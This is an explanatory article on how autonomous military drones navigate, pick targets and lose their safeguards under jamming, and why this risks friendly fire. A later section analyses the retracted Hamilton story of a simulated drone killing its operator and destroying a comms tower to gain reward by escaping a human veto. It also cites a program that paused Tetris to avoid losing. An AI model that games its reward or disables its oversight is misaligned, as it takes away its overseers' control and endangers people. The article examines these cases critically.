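# Friendly fire and loss of control in fully autonomous drones

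## How a drone finds its way, chooses a target and takes orders

A fully autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or vehicle that picks and attacks targets after launch with no further human decision. Most armed drones need a pilot to fly them by radio, or at least to show the software what to hit. But in Ukraine, where both armies disrupt each other's radio signals, developers have moved more and more of the pilot's work to software on the drone. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, describes Russian designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

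A weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy blocks the radio, but its own operators then cannot watch it, correct it or call it off. This creates two dangers for their own side. Friendly fire, which soldiers also call fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces. Loss of control means that a drone moves or attacks in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The two can occur separately. A drone can hit a friendly truck while every part works as built, and a drone with a dead radio can still complete the mission its crew wanted.

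### From launch to impact

The war in Ukraine relies heavily on the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, which a pilot flies using video from its nose camera. Ukrainian firms made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. With different software, nearly the same airframe can serve, with decreasing human involvement, as a piloted weapon, a semi-autonomous one, which may steer itself to targets but engages only those a human has selected, or a fully autonomous one.

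| Step | Piloted | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the way | Pilot steers by the video picture | Operator steers, or sets a route | Operator sets a route or search area before launch |
| Command and video links | Pilot needs both until impact | Operator needs both until the target is marked | Operator may have no link at all |
| Detecting objects | Pilot searches the picture | Software may suggest targets; operator chooses one | Operator chooses only the kinds of target, before launch |
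| Terminal guidance | Pilot flies the final dive | Operator can correct the dive while the link lasts | Operator does nothing |
| Warhead | Pilot decides to strike | Operator decides by marking the target | Operator's last decision is the launch |

A drone usually works out its position from two sources. A satellite receiver times the signals from several navigation satellites, such as those of GPS, and calculates its distance from each. Inertial sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, which the autopilot adds up to estimate how far the drone has moved since its last known position. The inertial estimate needs no outside signal, but it drifts, so the autopilot keeps correcting it with satellite fixes. Without that correction, a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts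 the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

Those fixes are an obvious target for an enemy. Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or detect an opponent's signals, and the defence against this. Jamming means drowning out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a true one. The autopilot can detect when a jammed receiver stops giving a position, but a spoofed receiver gives a wrong position that looks valid, and the drone may follow it with no sign of trouble. Some Ukrainian long-range drones therefore carry another means of finding their position. According to CSIS, an onboard computer compares the view from the drone's sensors with stored satellite and terrain data, along routes that often have more than 1,000 waypoints.

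The command link carries the pilot's control inputs to the drone, and the video link carries the picture back. Both normally run by radio and can fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block the signal, and pilots told CSIS of delays of two to three seconds. Jamming cuts either link. Spoofing the command link is harder because the false signal has to pass for the operator's own, and encryption protects against that.

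When a drone loses contact with its pilot, it follows the lost-link behaviour its makers programmed. It may hover, land, turn for home or carry on. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a mode that the pilot switches on when interference begins, and which holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. CSIS calls this a fail-safe, and it does save the drone from a crash, but it is less obviously safe for people in the drone's path, because nobody can steer the drone until it leaves the jammed area.

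Near the target, an object detector may take over the search. This is a neural network trained on labelled pictures and kept small so that it can run on cheap chips. It examines each video frame, draws boxes around shapes that resemble its training examples, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer real targets but accepting more false ones, so whoever sets it decides in advance which error to prefer. CSIS reports that recognition ranges in combat have grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre on average.

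ZIR, one of the Ukrainian kits in the CSIS study, identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, but these categories don't show which side a target belongs to. Developers can train a detector to recognise a particular Russian tank, and Ukraine's defence ministry has built a labelled collection of images for such work. This helps tell the two sides apart only where their equipment differs, and both armies still use Soviet-designed vehicles. CSIS also mentions software that would rank targets partly by their distance from friendly forces, but says the systems in use in early 2025 did only basic recognition and tracking.

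Terminal guidance is onboard steering during the last part of the flight, usually by following the target in the camera image. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, the pilot flips one switch and a red square closes around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. A tracker like this follows the target's appearance, so the square can settle on a similar vehicle that crosses in front of the target. Operators describe the precision as a "reasonable impact radius", which is good enough to hit a tank but not a chosen spot on it.

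Jamming or spoofing radio signals does not affect this stage, because the camera, computer and motors are all on board. That protection is its appeal, but once the drone has begun its dive without a link, an operator who sees a mistake from a second drone overhead cannot intervene.

The last step is detonating or releasing the warhead. On a one-way drone, it goes off at or near impact. Factory-made munitions normally have a safety device that keeps the charge inert until the weapon is clear of its crew. Many FPV drones carry improvised charges, so their crews depend on whatever safety device, if any, the workshop fitted. Other drones drop a bomb and fly home. When CSIS spoke to The Fourth Law, the company was testing a way to release bombs without a pilot.

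### Why jamming favours autonomy

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS, and use larger installations to disrupt wider areas. The small jammers cut off the pilot's video just as the final approach begins. If the drone has locked on to the target before it enters the jammed zone, losing the link matters much less.

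CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, and says that one or two drones can then do what took eight or nine. These estimates come from a study based on interviews, some of them with companies that sell the modules, and not from a controlled trial. Skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent by hand, so part of the gain probably comes from helping weak pilots and not from beating jammers. Even compared with skilled pilots, the gain is a strong reason to buy the modules, as is the reduction in training time to somewhere between half an hour and a day.

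An army's own jammers can also disrupt its drones. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones in shared airspace. This interference is another reason to want drones that can operate despite jamming. Adoption of AI-enhanced drones started small, with 10,000 on order in 2024, compared with nearly two million drones built. By October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article on drone autonomy, described growing use on the battlefield and asked whether electronic warfare was losing its effect.

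The main alternative to autonomy as a protection against jamming is a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the thin glass fibre behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel through the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* rates the disruption of control as negligible. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. In at least one large force, then, autonomy is not the most common answer to jamming.

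The cable also has drawbacks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, lists recorded ranges from 5 kilometres up to 40 or 50, and a longer cable needs a bigger and heavier reel. The Kyiv Independent notes that a bigger reel needs a larger drone. Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones*, a guide to the technology, says operators worry most about the cable snapping or tangling, especially near trees, buildings and power lines, and sudden manoeuvres are difficult. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) found that Ukraine struggled to make the drones at scale and to a consistent standard.

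The choice between a fibre-optic link and onboard autonomy considerably affects the risk to one's own troops. With a fibre-optic link, a person watches the target until impact and can still steer the drone away. Onboard autonomy removes this safeguard in exchange for longer range, lower weight and greater freedom of movement.

### Where semi-autonomous ends and autonomous begins

The most often cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to update. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which do not wait for permission to attack, though a person can step in and end the attack. The Congressional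 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a human is popularly said to be "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

Whether a drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. Under the directive, choosing a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, counts as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank does not. A drone ordered to hit a specific column is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if ordered to hit any tank in the valley. VGI-9 is semi-autonomous because the pilot marks the target, although CSIS at one point calls its unaided dive a "fully autonomous strike", and sales material uses the term even more loosely.

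The boundary can also move during a flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the software then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human has selected them. Such a search could also pick out a friendly tank.

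The same drone hardware can attack with or without a human decision. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. A setting or an order determines which mode the drone uses. If jamming cuts the link to the supervisor, a supervised weapon also becomes unsupervised in practice, unless its software breaks off the attack.

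States have no binding common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, but on 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group adopted a characterisation by consensus. It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the text a mixed success, partly because the loose word "combination" could include sensors and data systems that only supply information to a weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair described the text as a "working characterization" in which capability counts, whatever purpose the designers had. Read literally, that would cover an Altius-type drone even while a human approves every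 shot.

A treaty might have settled such questions, but in November 2026 opposition from countries including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states have put off deciding whether it will be binding.

### Four different accidents

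When people speak of a drone turning on its own side, they may mean any of four events, with different causes and different remedies.

The gravest error is an attack on friendly forces, in which the drone strikes a vehicle or a group of soldiers from its own side. The classic protection is identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded query and treats a correct coded reply as proof that the target is friendly. A missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, the reply may be jammed, or the target may be a soldier who never had a transponder, as most infantry do not. The US directive uses a broader term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including civilians as well as one's own troops.

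A drone can also stray into friendly territory without attacking anything. It may run out of power over a field, or come down in an allied country with its explosive charge intact. The usual safeguard is a geofence, a boundary in the drone's software outside which it must not fly or attack. The software compares this boundary with the drone's own estimate of its position, so if the estimate is wrong, the drone can cross the boundary without the software detecting it.

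Most injuries to the launch crew happen when a charge goes off early or a drone falls back on the people who launched it. The same accidents happen with piloted drones. Better fuzes and stricter handling would help prevent them, but a perfect object detector would not, because they have little to do with target selection.

In the remaining case, the drone's own side shoots it down. A gunner sees a small unmarked aircraft, has a few seconds to decide and fires. This is friendly fire in the ordinary sense, but the gunner or the air defence system makes the mistake, and usually only a machine is lost. Any count of "friendly fire involving drones" that includes such cases will overstate the danger drones pose to their own troops.

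## How jamming can disable several safeguards at once

Armies have several ways to keep an armed drone from attacking its own side. An operator can send an override, a command that stops or changes an action the drone has begun. A geofence keeps the drone out of friendly territory. Identification friend or foe (IFF) or a map of friendly positions marks the units that the drone must not attack, and live video lets a person check the target before impact. All of these safeguards depend on radio, including the geofence, which relies on satellite navigation. Jamming can therefore disable several of them at once, whereas unrelated faults would rarely disable them all on one flight.

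| Safeguard | Radio signal it needs | What happens without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Command link from operator to drone | The operator cannot stop the attack |
| Geofence | Satellite navigation | The boundary moves as the position estimate drifts |
| IFF | Coded query and coded reply | Friendly units look the same as units that never reply |
| Friendly-position data | Updates by data link | The map shows where units were at the last update |
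| Video confirmation | Video link from drone to operator | Nobody sees the target before impact |

A jammer may block only some of a drone's signals, because satellite navigation, video and the command link use different frequencies. A drone can lose satellite navigation for a whole flight and still send clear video. But some safeguards depend on each other. An operator without video cannot see that the drone has turned towards a friendly truck, so a working command link is of little use. Spoofing can defeat the geofence even when no signal is missing.

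### Why the odds do not multiply

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards. Scharre calls this "common-mode failure" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. When the plant lost grid power after the 2011 earthquake, the reactors shut down as planned and diesel generators took over the cooling. The plant also had 30-foot flood walls, but the earthquake had set off a tsunami of more than 40 feet, which knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. The plant had prepared for an earthquake, a power cut and a flood, but not for all of them together.

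Suppose, for illustration, that a drone has three safeguards and each fails on 5 percent of flights. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 percent of flights, or one in 8,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a jammer that disables all three. That cause alone makes all three fail on 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent of flights. The remaining failures coincide by chance on another 0.045³, or about 0.009 percent. All three safeguards then fail together on about one flight in 200, roughly 40 times as often as if the failures were independent.

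A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. The chance of all four failing together would stay at about one in 200, because a jammer that disables the first three would also disable the fourth. If the safeguards failed independently, that chance would be one in 160,000.

A drone that has lost every safeguard can fire on a friendly unit only if the unit is within reach and the object detector classifies it as a target. On the other hand, a jamming share of a tenth is probably too low for fully autonomous drones, since armies want them specifically for places where they expect jamming.

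### What a drone does when the link goes dead

An autopilot typically starts its lost-link behaviour after a set time without a signal. The silence may come from an enemy jammer, a hill, a broken antenna or the army's own jammers, and the autopilot often cannot distinguish between them. The commander may even have ordered the silence. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a commander may care more about surprising the enemy than about an operator's ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

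Returning to the launch point makes sense for a camera drone, but an armed drone that does so brings its explosive charge back to its crew. It also navigates with the same position estimate that jamming or spoofing may have corrupted. If a false signal has shifted that estimate by two kilometres, the drone lands two kilometres from the launch point, perhaps on a neighbouring unit that has had no warning. Soldiers there would see an unmarked aircraft arriving from the enemy's direction and might well shoot at it while it is overhead.

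Loitering, or circling in one place, gives the link time to recover from a short interruption. During a longer one, the wind can carry a drone without satellite fixes away from its intended circle, and when the battery runs out, the drone falls on whatever is underneath. Landing at once avoids the drift but leaves an explosive charge on the ground, possibly on a road that the drone's own side uses, and somebody then has to deal with it.

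A drone that self-destructs when it loses its link leaves no live charge behind and no intact drone for the enemy to study. But if a friendly jammer cuts the link seconds after launch, the drone may explode above the launch crew. A rule against self-destruction near home would prevent this, but if the software measures the distance by satellite position, jamming the satellite signal disables both the rule and the geofence.

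Continuing the attack makes a drone useful under jamming and at least carries the explosive charge away from its crew. But nobody can call the drone off if a friendly patrol has reached the target area since launch. The straight-line holding mode of the Ukrainian VGI-9 system has a milder form of the same problem.

Scharre sorts weapons by what they may attack after losing contact. A "fail-safe" drone engages only targets that a human has already approved, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack new targets that it finds itself, which a fully autonomous drone does with or without a link. Even a fail-safe drone could hit friendly soldiers if they have captured an approved target since contact was lost. A fail-dangerous vehicle could fire on a friendly team that came to recover it.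 Scharre acknowledges that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes be less risky overall for friendly forces. A plausible case is an air defence gun that would otherwise stop firing under jamming and let rockets through to the base.

### How long an error lasts and how far it spreads

Scharre is concerned with both the likelihood of an error and its "damage potential", the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do before a human can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's speed and range, and the time someone needs to notice the error and intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each target, so an operator who sees one bad attack can refuse the next. The first bad attack can still happen, as it did in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. With a supervised weapon, the harm grows while the operator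 works out what is wrong. A fully autonomous weapon that is out of contact continues until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

Scharre compares four weapons for attacking radars, two of them hypothetical, and assumes that all four use the same sensor and software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew already knows about or suspects. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, and dives into a radar when it detects one. If the shared software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, a Harpy would be much more likely than a HARM to find one, though it could still hit only one. A reusable autonomous drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack several. If the drone had to radio for approval of each target, a human could prevent the first mistake or stop the drone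 after it.

Like the Harpy, most FPV drones can each destroy at most one wrong target. The larger danger is the number of drones in use at once. A flaw in one drone's software is likely to exist in every identical copy, and Scharre warns that this could lead to "mass fratricide". Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. In his clearest example of a fleet-wide error, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific had their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the International Date Line, a condition that testing had missed.

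Identical software makes errors happen together, though it does not by itself raise their average number. In another invented example, an army sends out 1,000 drones per operation, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking a friendly vehicle. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about ten such attacks per operation, and rarely more than 18. If instead all the drones share one flaw, triggered by a condition that occurs in one operation out of 100, then on average 99 out of 100 operations pass without an accident, and in the remaining one every drone attacks a friendly vehicle. The average is still ten per operation. But a thousand such attacks in one operation could cripple an army, and the many quiet operations beforehand would have given its commanders good reason to trust the drones.

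Real fleets probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because identical drones fly over different places and see different things. The first snow of winter or an ally's new type of vehicle could trigger the same mistake in many of them. Jamming is especially troublesome because it can affect every drone in an area at once and also cuts the links through which operators might have noticed the first mistake. Drones that exchange data can also pass errors to one another. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) lists disrupted communication between operator and swarm, and the inherent unpredictability of some swarms, among the obstacles to human control.

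Self-driving cars are a partial civilian parallel. Cummings (2026) reports that 50 percent of autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2023 involved another vehicle hitting the car from behind, compared with around 30 percent for human drivers. The likely reason is false detection, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Cummings notes that the cause of the false detections is unknown. The crashes suggest that machines can repeat a kind of mistake that human drivers make less often, but they happened one at a time, so they are not evidence of a whole fleet failing together.

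### Accidents in which most parts work

Scharre's case also rests on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the theory, serious accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to step in.

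In Scharre's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

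A jammed drone could have the same kind of accident without any part of it breaking down. Suppose it loses satellite navigation and the autopilot switches to its inertial sensors, as it should. The position estimate drifts, so the drone's search area shifts over a friendly trench. The geofence software checks the wrong position against the boundary and detects no violation. The detector correctly recognises a truck, but both armies use that model, and the operator who could have identified it has no picture because the video link is jammed too.

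A cheap quadcopter is far simpler than a nuclear reactor, so the theory probably fits the wider network of drones, maps, jammers and crews better than the single drone. UNIDIR takes this wider view and counts the enemy, the users and the environment among the sources of failure. Scharre himself thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings. But even a simple drone can be tightly coupled, since it may take only seconds to go from choosing a target to hitting it.

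High reliability theorists dispute that such accidents are inevitable. They argue that good organisation, constant training and backup systems can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. UNIDIR reproduces a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which the two schools disagree about backups. High reliability theorists see them as a way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, while normal accident theorists reply that they make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. It is easy to imagine a drone crew that counts on four safeguards launching closer to its own troops than a crew that counts on one.

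The best evidence for the optimists in Scharre's study is the safety record of American submarines. The U.S. Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre considers it effectively impossible to apply the same standards to all autonomous weapons in many countries. Ukraine alone makes drones by the million, and can spend much less time and money on each one than a navy spends on a submarine.

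UNIDIR's later work adds the problem of bad data. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common faults as incomplete data, poor-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data a system encounters in the field, which engineers call distribution shift. Jamming can leave a drone with incomplete data, while spoofing supplies false data. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) concludes that autonomous systems cannot always perform in real use as they did in tests, and will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

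Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive at a military sensor company showed off software that could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software also marked a person in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for a mistake like this once they know of it, but if an error never appeared in testing, they may have no reason to doubt the machine until after the attack. Holland Michel told the magazine that errors can also spread. In his example, a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area probably contains no civilians, and soldiers act on the report because they have no time to check it. An outdated map of friendly positions could similarly mislead an attack drone.

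Every drone maker in Ukraine expects jamming, but it is hard to predict how jamming will combine with an outdated map, a drifting position and an unfamiliar vehicle. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, similarly concludes that nobody can fully assure the reliability of such weapons, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and meet unexpected situations. However, more than half of the articles are position papers, so the review mostly reports specialists' opinions and contains few measurements.

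### How an army could limit the danger

None of this rules out every use of autonomy. In 2021, Spazian and colleagues thought that limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions, could be feasible and lawful. They doubted that weapons performing every step of a mission alone were technically feasible, militarily desirable or lawful, though Russian designs have since weakened the doubt about technical feasibility.

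The most dependable limit is probably a timer, because it needs no outside signal. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second and disarms itself after two minutes, it cannot attack anything more than three kilometres from where the countdown began, apart from the effect of wind. This holds even if the satellite receiver reports a false position. A limit on the search area is more precise, but it depends on an accurate position estimate. With either limit, the drone will find fewer enemy targets because it has less time or space to search.

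Even one safeguard that needs no radio can make it much less likely that all of them fail together. Suppose a timer, which jamming cannot affect, replaces one of the three safeguards that each fail 5 percent of the time. The two remaining radio safeguards fail together on about 0.7 percent of flights. The timer also fails on 5 percent of those, so all three fail on 0.035 percent of flights, or about one in 2,800 instead of one in 200. A fibre-optic cable helps more because it preserves both the picture and the override. A camera that recognises friendly vehicles also works without radio, but it may share the weaknesses of the detector that picks the targets, especially if both use the same images.

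Jamming may not cut every link. Scharre expects capable militaries to have jam-resistant radios, although with less range and capacity, and suggests that a person in a nearby vehicle could use them to approve targets. Each attack would need a new decision, so the operator would act like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Some might prefer to cut the link on purpose so that an enemy cannot hack the drone through it. Scharre calls this a strange choice, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance and the army would have given up its means of regaining control.

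Another possible remedy is a mixed fleet, in which drones run different software so that one flaw does not affect them all. This would imitate the variety among human soldiers that Scharre values, but it would also complicate training, repairs and supply. The benefit depends on how different the programs are. If several companies train their detectors on the same government image collection, their drones may all make the same mistake about a vehicle missing from it.

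Piloted drones also fail under jamming. A pilot who loses the video can no longer steer away from friendly soldiers, and the drone may crash among them with its explosive charge. But a piloted drone that loses its link does not normally search for another target. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest when the drone would otherwise fall at random near its own lines, and weakest when it would otherwise have attacked nothing. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* observes that the risk of friendly fire at machine speed encourages militaries to keep humans involved as a fail-safe. Jamming encourages them to rely less on humans, who may be unable to intervene without a link.

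### Why these arguments give no accident rate

Theory can explain how an accident might happen, but not how often. Scharre advises readers to distrust confident estimates of the risk, and cites the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among NASA's working engineers, to one in 100,000, among its managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

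Judging the risk of friendly fire requires knowing how often drones encounter friendly units, as well as a reliable failure rate. Scharre notes that a weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of friendly fire may sound safe. If that is the chance at each encounter with a friendly unit, a million encounters would produce about 100 such attacks. In 2016 he had no combat record of fully autonomous drones from which to estimate the failure rate or the number of encounters. To measure the rate, an army would have to count how many flights passed within reach of friendly troops, how often jamming disabled the safeguards on those flights, and how many of those flights ended in an attack on its own side.

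## The story of the drone that killed its operator

In the best-known story about armed drones, the drone's own software, rather than jamming, cuts it off from its operator. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story in May 2023 at a London summit of the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's account of the talk. Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval for each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone began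 destroying the communication tower used to send it orders.

The story went viral, and on 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Navy Times (2023) carried a statement from the same day by an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, who also denied that any such simulation had taken place and said the colonel's remarks were probably "taken out of context". That explanation does not quite agree with Hamilton's, because the society had quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation". Journalists who wrote about a simulation were repeating his mistake.

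The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also looked into the story in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). It could not trace the thought experiment to its source, or check every simulation that the Air Force and its partners may have run, but it found no evidence that the incident occurred. Hamilton still defended the point of the story, saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore an argument about how such software would behave, and its strength depends on its assumptions.

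### Why removing the operator could pay

The argument relies on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Suppose a simulation contains ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys scores seven points. If it kills the operator early and nothing else stops it from attacking the forbidden sites, it scores ten. Training would then favour killing the operator, without anyone intending this and without any hostility in the software.

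Suppose the trainers deduct five points for killing the operator. The drone then gets only five points, fewer than it gets by obeying, so the deduction works. But destroying the communication tower still earns it ten, because the deduction covers only the operator. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone could fly behind a hill where orders can't reach it. Researchers call this a misspecified objective. The score leaves out something its designers care about, and the drone learns to exploit the omission.

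Killing the operator raises the drone's score only if a "no" stops the attack and the drone may attack when it gets no answer. If it cannot fire without a "yes", killing the operator reduces its score to zero, so it does best by keeping the operator alive. If it can ignore a "no" and still collect the point, it has no need to attack anything but the missile site. In Hamilton's version the human gives the final go or no-go, which sounds more like a drone that needs a "yes". The War Zone noticed the problem and asked whether the software could somehow rewrite its own parameters. It also asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of ruling such attacks out, for example with a geofence.

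Supervised weapons attack if they receive no order to stop, and so do drones that continue an attack after losing their link. A fully autonomous drone with no link gains nothing by killing its operator, because the operator cannot stop it. The story therefore applies mainly to supervised weapons.

Even with such a weapon, the story needs three more things:

- The software must have learned from a score that counts destroyed targets, or must pursue such a score in flight.
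- It must represent the operator's role, at least as a link between a certain person or tower and the orders that stop attacks.
- It must have the means to act on this, which include finding the operator and aiming at something that is not on its target list.

A drone can learn the link between operator and orders by trial and error, without any real understanding. But the simulation would have to include an operator whom the drone can kill and whose death stops the orders. Somebody would have to program this, and a developer who thought of it would probably be testing for this failure.

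In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Scharre says that learning programs often do surprising things because they follow their instructions literally or find a flaw in the scoring. They rarely do so because they have understood their situation and turned on their controller. His example is a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. He expected the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons to catch anything of the kind.

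Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office that helped revise its autonomy policy, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment was an example of the department taking safety seriously. It is weak evidence of that, because Hamilton said the idea came from outside the military.

### Fielded drones have no such score

In most fielded drones that steer themselves, only the object detector learns from a score, which measures how well its boxes and labels match those on the training pictures. Destroying targets does not affect the score. The guidance code is fixed, and the software never compares a future in which the operator is alive with one in which he is dead. New Atlas describes earlier autonomous systems in general as elaborate if-then flowcharts.

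Wreckage from Russian drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 gives an unusually direct look at such software. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drones had small Nvidia computers and no radio antennas. The computer in one of them was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read its stored terrain images and the code that specified which objects to attack. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the weapon a preprogrammed tool, trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. That training may have involved a score for hits. But the drone had no antenna to receive orders, so no operator could have lowered such a score by refusing permission to strike.

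A drone like this could still kill its operator if he stood beside something on its target list, but it would attack him for the same reason it attacks anyone else.

### What changes when a language model gives the orders

In 2026 the US military began to seek more complex systems. In January it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to command drones in plain language instead of clicking through menus. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that later phases of the challenge include finding and attacking targets.

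Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's technology would only translate commands, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project. According to The Decoder, several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme had advanced by 19 November, but that the Pentagon was withholding the results until the end of the challenge. It is therefore not publicly known how autonomous the competing systems are.

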